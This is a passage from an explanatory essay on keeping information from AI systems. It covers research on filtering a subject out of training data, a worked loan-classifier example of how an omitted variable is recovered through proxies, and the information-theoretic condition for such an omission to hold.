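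How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so the model might add little. EleutherAI also suggests that companies that run their own models could benefit by training a model without the subject and then giving only trusted users access to a database that covers it.

The researchers also added false documents about the subject, expecting them to confuse the models further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text with the right vocabulary helped the models guess the answers, even if its claims were wrong.

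Filtering works less well for general behaviour, such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but can behave badly without any precise knowledge. Their evidence is limited to one subject, fairly small models and multiple-choice questions.

### How an omitted variable returns

If a bank removes ethnic group from the data it uses to train a loan classifier, the classifier can still treat the groups differently. Other variables, such as address, often contain much of the same information.

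Suppose a town has two groups of equal size. Of group A, 90% live in the north and 10% in the south, and for group B the shares are reversed. In the past, loan officers approved 80% of applicants from A and 40% from B, wherever they lived. The bank trains a classifier to predict these decisions from the district alone. In the north, it learns an approval rate of

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 76\%$$

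and in the south it learns 44%. If the bank approves people at random at these rates, it will approve 72.8% of A and 47.2% of B. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 25.6, although the classifier has no variable for group.

A bank would more likely approve everyone whose predicted rate is above 50%. It would then accept every applicant from the north and none from the south. That is 90% of A and 10% of B, so removing the variable has doubled the gap.

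More inputs make the omitted variable easier to recover. If a person's first name also indicates the right group 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the district, then whenever the two agree they are right with probability

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 98.8\%$$

To find out when an omission holds, let $z$ be the omitted variable and $x$ everything the system does receive. If $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ after input $x$, then

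$$P(a \mid z) = \sum_x \pi(a \mid x)\,P(x \mid z)$$

If $x$ is equally likely whatever the value of $z$, the right-hand side is the same for every $z$, so the system's actions cannot depend on $z$ no matter what it has learned. If some input is more common with one value of $z$ than with another, a system that takes a certain action only after that input will treat the two values differently. The omission is therefore secure against every possible policy exactly when

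$$P(x \mid z) = P(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } z$$

This means that the system's inputs carry no information about the omitted variable. Processing them cannot add any, because if $t$ is computed from $x$, it contains at most as much information about $z$ as $x$ does, a standard result that Rosas and colleagues also use. In the lending example, knowing someone's group takes one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and the district supplies 0.53 bits.

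A particular policy can ignore the omitted variable even if the condition fails. The difference between the two groups' approval rates is

$$(0.9 - 0.1)\,(\pi_{\text{north}} - \pi_{\text{south}})$$

which is zero if the bank treats both districts alike. To check a more complicated classifier for such a gap, somebody needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The bank may therefore have to keep a record of the variable that it withholds from the classifier.

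This condition is very different from the one that makes an omission harmless for computation. If two variables always have the same value, a designer can drop either one to save memory, because the other contains the same information. For the same reason, dropping only one of them doesn't keep the system ignorant of that information.

The condition also has to cover everything the system will receive after training, including prompts, search results and the effects of its own actions. These inputs have to be checked in combination. If one file contains random numbers and another contains those numbers added to a secret, neither file alone reveals anything about the secret, but anyone with both can recover it by subtraction.

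Few useful tasks meet the condition completely. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. The designer of a public transport system needs to know where people live and when they travel. Removing everything that carries information about people would leave the AI system with almost nothing to base its design on.
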